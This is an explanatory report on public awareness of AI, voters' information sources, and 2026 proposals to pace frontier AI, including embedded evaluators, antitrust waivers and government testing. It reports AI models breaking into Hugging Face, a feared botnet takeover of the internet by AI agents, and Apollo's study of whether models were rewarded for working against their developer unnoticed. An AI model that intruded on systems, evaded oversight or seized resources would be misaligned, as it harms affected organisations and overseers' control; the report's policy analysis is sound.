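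That result is less alarming than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so the database idea is partly right. Voters can also judge AI policy without understanding next-word prediction.

Knowing that AI makes things up matters more. In the same test, 51% knew what "hallucination" means, and Mishra concluded that the other half of the public doesn't know AI can invent facts. But the question may have tested whether people knew the word more than whether they understood the idea. In a representative May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026)).

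People may know that AI makes mistakes and still not notice them. In YouGov's British survey, one in nine people who use AI daily to find facts said they had never seen it hallucinate. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked 960 Americans about 24 imaginary situations in which AI could fail. It concluded that people can use AI competently without knowing about potentially harmful ways companies develop it.

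None of these surveys tested whether people know what the newest models can do. The closest is YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, which polled 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Of those polled, 33% believed AI could think better than the average person and 29% believed it was worse. They were just as divided on whether AI could think better than the average computer programmer.

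However, "thinking" is a vague word, and the answers partly reflect how people feel about the humans being compared with AI. 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, while 37% said it thinks better than Barack Obama. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to rank AI above members of the other party than above members of their own.

### Awareness of AI and of the companies

Pollsters more often ask how much people have heard about AI. Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) covers 37 countries, with interviews of 42,151 adults outside the United States between February and May. More than half of adults in Japan and Germany had heard or read "a lot" about AI, compared with 4% in Bangladesh. That share rose in a year by 10 percentage points in Britain and 14 in Nigeria.

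In the United States the share rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Nearly all of that increase came by 2025, when the share was 47%. Pew also asked what technology first came to mind when people thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

People who have heard a lot about AI may still not know who makes it. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and half were not familiar with the company's chief executive. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents in the same poll were not familiar with OpenAI's Sam Altman.

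People seem to answer fairly honestly when asked what they have heard of. When Caltech asked registered voters which technology companies they had heard of, it included an invented one called Moros, and only 1.8% claimed to know it. Pollsters could also include an invented name when asking people whether they have heard of Mythos or the Hugging Face breach.

### Why impressions go out of date

Most people judge AI by the chatbot they use, which may be well behind the best one. Free services often run smaller or older models, or limit use of the strongest ones. Epoch AI's *Claude usage rose* (2026) reports three surveys from March and April in which only 3.0% to 4.4% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. Most Americans therefore had not recently used even the public version of the model family that alarmed governments that spring.

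Better access to AI can change people's views of its progress. Singal (2026) writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that using the paid version of Claude every day has made him less sympathetic to people who dismiss AI progress as hype.

People can't get around restricted releases by paying. The public could never try Mythos Preview, and someone who pays for Claude Fable 5.2 and asks about hacking may get an answer from an older model. People have to rely on test results instead, which are easy to misread. Many readers would mistake METR's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the time Mythos Preview can work alone.

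Even pollsters fall behind advances in AI. On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans whether AI would one day solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859.

### Why voters stay uninformed

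The American economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters are right not to study politics closely. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who spends days learning about the candidates gets almost nothing in return. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. A simple version of the calculation is:

gain from learning = chance of casting the deciding vote × chance that learning improves the vote × value of the better result

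Suppose a voter has a one in 10 million chance of casting the deciding vote, reading about AI has a one in ten chance of leading to a better choice, and the better result would be worth $100,000 to the voter. The expected gain from reading is then a tenth of a cent, while even a quick read of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would take about eight hours.

The calculation changes for a voter who cares about other people. If the better outcome were worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, the same odds would give an expected gain of $3,400, enough to justify eight hours of reading. But if a ten-minute shortcut leads to the same choice, even this voter should take it.

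Downs expected voters to save effort by relying on parties and experts. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that people can learn this way from a speaker who they believe is knowledgeable and shares their interests. If they aren't sure about the speaker's interests, it helps if the speaker would suffer for lying or if somebody can check the speaker's claims.

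Lupia had found evidence for such shortcuts in California, where voters in 1988 faced five rival ballot measures on insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry wanted, voted much like people who had studied them.

That shortcut works less well for AI because the companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI wants a tougher disclosure law in California, while the trade group NetChoice objects to compulsory audits. A voter who wanted to oppose the industry's position would have trouble working out what it is. Party labels don't help much either, since the AP-NORC poll found that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI.

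### Who informs the public, and who pays

Developers know the most about their models, but they also have the most to gain from what people believe about them. They also pay for some of the research on public opinion. Anthropic, for example, ran a large survey of Americans and chose the questions itself. The survey found that people want accountability from the companies building AI, a result that does little to flatter Anthropic.

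Government testers have no product to sell, but CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so Americans who want a government's view of a new model have to rely on Britain's AISI. METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations but depends on them for access to their models.

Journalists and newsletter writers turn this material into something people can read. Zvi Mowshowitz reads system cards hundreds of pages long and reports on them for his readers. Quanta Magazine, which names the Simons Foundation as its supporter, publishes *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. Many newsletters depend on subscriptions, which makes them independent of developers but gives them a reason to please their readers. Wiblin's podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on dangers such as those from AI. Listeners who know this can take it into account,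 but they can't check a poll he cites without naming it.

Specialists' work can have an effect even if few people read it. Readers of the Fable 5 card got Anthropic to change a hidden safeguard within 48 hours. Public trackers such as Releasebot and the Artificial Analysis index also serve mainly specialists, because they list new models and higher scores but seldom explain why they matter to voters. A tracker of politicians may be more useful to voters at election time. Lau and colleagues report that Tech Policy Press is recording which lawmakers have promised to investigate technology companies, so voters could later check whether they did so.

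Chatbots have become a source of political information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that up to 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots to find information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In a randomised trial, people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. This is encouraging for most subjects, but the trial didn't test questions about AI policy, where the chatbot's maker has a stake in the answer.

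### When the sources disagree

The Riemann proof shows how hard it can be to choose between sources, even when one side is clearly right. On the day of the announcement, Gulf News ran an AFP report under the headline *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The report correctly said that no outsider had verified the proof, and noted that Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market the day before.

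The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library said they had "full confidence" in the proof. But a woman who described herself as a physics graduate student had already claimed to find a flaw in it. She repeated the claim after the confirmation, and Singal reports that accounts with large followings spread it.

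Defector's essay *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2 December 2026) opens with a joke about how such news arrives, in which the narrator can't be sure whether it came from Reddit, Twitter, "some random blog" or the source itself. Readers who traced the news to its source had some reason to doubt it, since Anthropic had just gone public, and the mathematician himself acknowledged that people could view the timing cynically. Under Lupia and McCubbins's theory, though, they could still believe the claim whatever the company's motives, because others could check the proof and had done so.

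Disputes about AI's dangers are harder to settle. No program can certify that a model is safe, and specialists argued for two months about how far Mythos Preview was ahead of earlier models. Voters can find out who pays each side, but that doesn't tell them which side is right.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives a small group the time to study an issue that most voters lack. Organisers choose members by lottery, and the members hear from experts on several sides before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chairperson spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended liberalising the law. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

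Assemblies can also provide the kind of shortcut Lupia and McCubbins described. In Oregon, small panels of voters have studied ballot measures for several days and written a page of findings for the official voters' guide. Researchers found that people who read the page knew more about the measure. The panel members are not selling a product or running for office, so other voters have less reason to doubt their motives, although the organisers still choose the experts.

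Citizens' assemblies are too slow to keep up with AI releases. Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the final rules of the EU's AI Act. At the pace of autumn 2026, more than a dozen new models would come out while a panel met for five weekends over several months. An assembly would be better suited to questions that don't change with each new model, such as how much risk the public should accept in return for medical advances, or who should have the power to stop a release.

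## Proposals to slow development or speed up government

Courts, legislatures and testing agencies could keep up more easily if developers improved their models more slowly. In September 2026 the head of one of the largest developers proposed such a slowdown. Other proposals would speed up governments instead.

### What Amodei wants to slow

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, but not to stop training. Each company would take as long as it needed to make each advance safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had done so. A developer could still release models every few weeks if each was only a little more capable than the last.

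Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors since about the summer, which is known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable AI agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

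He saw little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones that existed then. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
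2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). But the supporters favored different methods, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he wanted competitors to test each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked Amodei's essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

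### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trains its models. METR did not have this kind of access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

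This gives the evaluators much of the information they lacked, though governments learn only what the evaluators are allowed to pass on. It gives nobody new authority. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a complaint about Anthropic or withdraw, but it can't fine the company.

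The first teams are also small. METR's team at Anthropic had six people in October. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against the company's intentions, and whether the company would notice if a model did so. At its autumn rate, OpenAI would release about eight models in that time. Apollo's findings should still be useful after those models are replaced, because it is studying the process that produces them.

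OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they give less access than Altman promised. Each group sees only some of what OpenAI's own researchers see, depending on what its study needs.

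Evaluators' funding can also create conflicts of interest. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract that large has a lot to lose from an unwelcome finding. The magazine also objects that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Governments could avoid many of these conflicts by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves.

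### The antitrust waiver

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that the waiver would let rival companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

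Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce competition law, responded the following week. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation would keep new competitors out, and the exemption would let the established companies cooperate. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

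The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had one of the best models and was about to go public. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up that caught up would become subject to them just when established companies had the most reason to want it slowed.

The companies may not need a waiver for everything they want to do. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for one. US authorities have also said that companies may share cybersecurity information. An agreement on a maximum rate of progress is much more likely to need legal protection. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid this problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. Amodei calls regulation the most effective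 method, since it also binds companies that don't want to cooperate.

### China and the difficulty of checking

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China was hostile too. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

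The United States would find it hard to slow down alone, judging by Amodei's own figures. He wants an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so the slowdown would use up their lead unless China also slowed down. Amodei proposes holding China back with tighter controls on chip exports.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, doubts that this would work. It describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to catch up. The second player stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that belief. If the model is right, evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face breach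 could influence China more than export controls do. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

The same article raises the problem of verification. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is SALT, the arms talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions.

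Even with access, it isn't obvious what to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to a pause. OpenAI has since published figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Amodei welcomed this as a yardstick. Embedded evaluators could check such figures at companies that let them in, but they couldn't tell the US government how fast a Chinese laboratory was moving or reassure the Chinese government about an American one.

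### What has changed since September

Releases did not slow down after Amodei's essay. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI released 13 models between then and the end of November, or about one every six days. The companies had probably trained many of these models before September, and Amodei had asked for slower improvement, not fewer releases. But METR estimated, using data up to late October, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so improvement doesn't seem to have slowed by then either.

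A slowdown would be visible first in training. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused work on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before its release, and in September it was reportedly holding back its largest planned training run until new safeguards were ready.

Anthropic acted later. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with a list of steps that he called experiments. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, gives the details:

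- Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable.

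The six-week delay could put a company at a serious disadvantage, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is much milder. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is larger than it looks. The table shows which models a company's researchers could use to develop the next one if the company trains a significantly better model every seven weeks, about the time between the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

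| Wait | Newest model | Model before it | Model before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 35 of 49 days | 14 days | Not needed |
| 60 days | Never | 38 days | 11 days |
| 90 days | Never | 8 days | 41 days |

With a 14-day wait, researchers would have the newest model most of the time, while with a 90-day wait they would usually be two models behind. A fixed wait also becomes stricter if the company releases models more often, because more of them come out during the wait.

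Evaluators could check a waiting period more easily than a rate of progress, since a company's records should show who used the model and for what. They would still have to settle disputes about purpose, because Anthropic can use the new model for safety and security work during the wait, and a tool that finds errors in training code helps with both safety work and building the next model.

Amodei also wants Congress to make testing compulsory and to let the testers block internal training as well as releases. Another rule he proposes would stop companies from training or deploying models whose safeguards hadn't improved along with their capabilities, much as the SAFE AI Act's growth limits could. Without such a law, Anthropic can end its experiments at any time.

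### Making government faster

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Slower development would give such institutions more time. Governments would also need expertise and authority to act faster, and no single proposal provides all three.

| Proposal | Obstacle it reduces | Main obstacles it leaves |
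|---|---|---|
| Slower development | Time | Information, expertise and authority |
| Evaluators inside companies | Information | Authority, and a shortage of expert staff |
| Permanent monitoring units | Expertise | Authority, and information that companies withhold |
| Special hiring and pay | Expertise | Information and authority |
| Powers delegated to agencies | Authority, and the time it takes to pass laws | Expertise |
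| Rules triggered by test results | Time spent deciding | Reliable information |
| Officials' own use of AI | Time spent reading and testing | Information that companies withhold, and authority |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, combines several of these proposals. It would make CAISI a permanent institution whose director reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI would get access to classified computers and staff from the national security agencies. It could also hire quickly and offer competitive pay, under rules like those of CHIPS for America, the government's semiconductor programme. AI researchers could join it temporarily.

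The closest thing to a measured result for special pay comes from Britain, where AISI pays high salaries and developers credit it in their system cards with more findings than CAISI. AISI also has a much larger budget, so pay may not explain the difference. Its expertise didn't help when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1.

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would eventually test the most capable models before every public release, apart from minor new versions. It could recommend fixes but not block a model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty, as it could under the American AI Security Act. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, so Americans would see test results again.

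OpenAI has a large stake in this design, under which it would face a test that couldn't stop a release, and federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. The blueprint also limits incident reports to deployed models, although one of the models that broke into Hugging Face six weeks later was unreleased. But OpenAI accepts yearly outside audits, penalties for breaking the rules and continued liability for severe harm, all of which could cost it money.

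Amodei disagrees with OpenAI on the two most important points. He wants testers who can block a model and would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But the draft bill that his company, Anthropic, circulated in the autumn would have displaced significant parts of state law, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

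Legislators could also let agencies update rules without amending the law, which would save months or years. The European Commission can already change the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, and OpenAI has proposed that CAISI write standards and certify outside assessors. But the agency needs people who can write good rules, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. Politicians can also suddenly restrict an agency that takes orders from them, as the White House did when it stopped CAISI from publishing.

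### Monitoring, triggers and officials' own use of AI

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that ministries, courts and regulators each keep a permanent function for monitoring what AI can do. The function would track how long models can work on their own, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in particular fields. Officials would use the results to spot new dangers and decide which tasks they can safely give to AI.

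Xavier would review the rules every three or six months. At the autumn's pace, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would release about 15 models in three months or 30 in six. To deal with this, he would set "if-then" triggers in advance, so that stricter controls start automatically if a model reaches a certain capability or incidents of a certain kind occur. His framework draws on existing reports and research, and he hasn't tested it in a real agency.

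Some triggers would be easy to design. In April 2026, for example, Britain could have decided to warn power and water companies as soon as any model completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. The warning would have gone out by May, when a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it. But a trigger works only if officials get the test result, and AISI got this one only because Anthropic let it test the model again.

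AI could also help officials read system cards. Checking five cards as long as Fable 5's takes about 133 hours. If an AI model picked out the passages that had changed since the previous card, and these made up a fifth of each card, an official could read them carefully in about 27 hours. OpenAI's blueprint also suggests using AI in technical assessments, and AISI's red team already automates some of its attacks.

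Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the finding. A government that used AI to test models would still need people to confirm the results, which was the slow part of Project Glasswing.

Officials would also depend on the companies they oversee, for example if they used Claude to read Anthropic's system card. To reduce this dependence, they could compare answers from two rival companies' models, or run an open-weight model on government computers. Xavier adds that public bodies benefit from AI only when they also change their routines and make clear who is responsible. Somebody in the agency would have to take responsibility when the AI missed a passage about a danger, and read enough of the original cards to know how often that happens.
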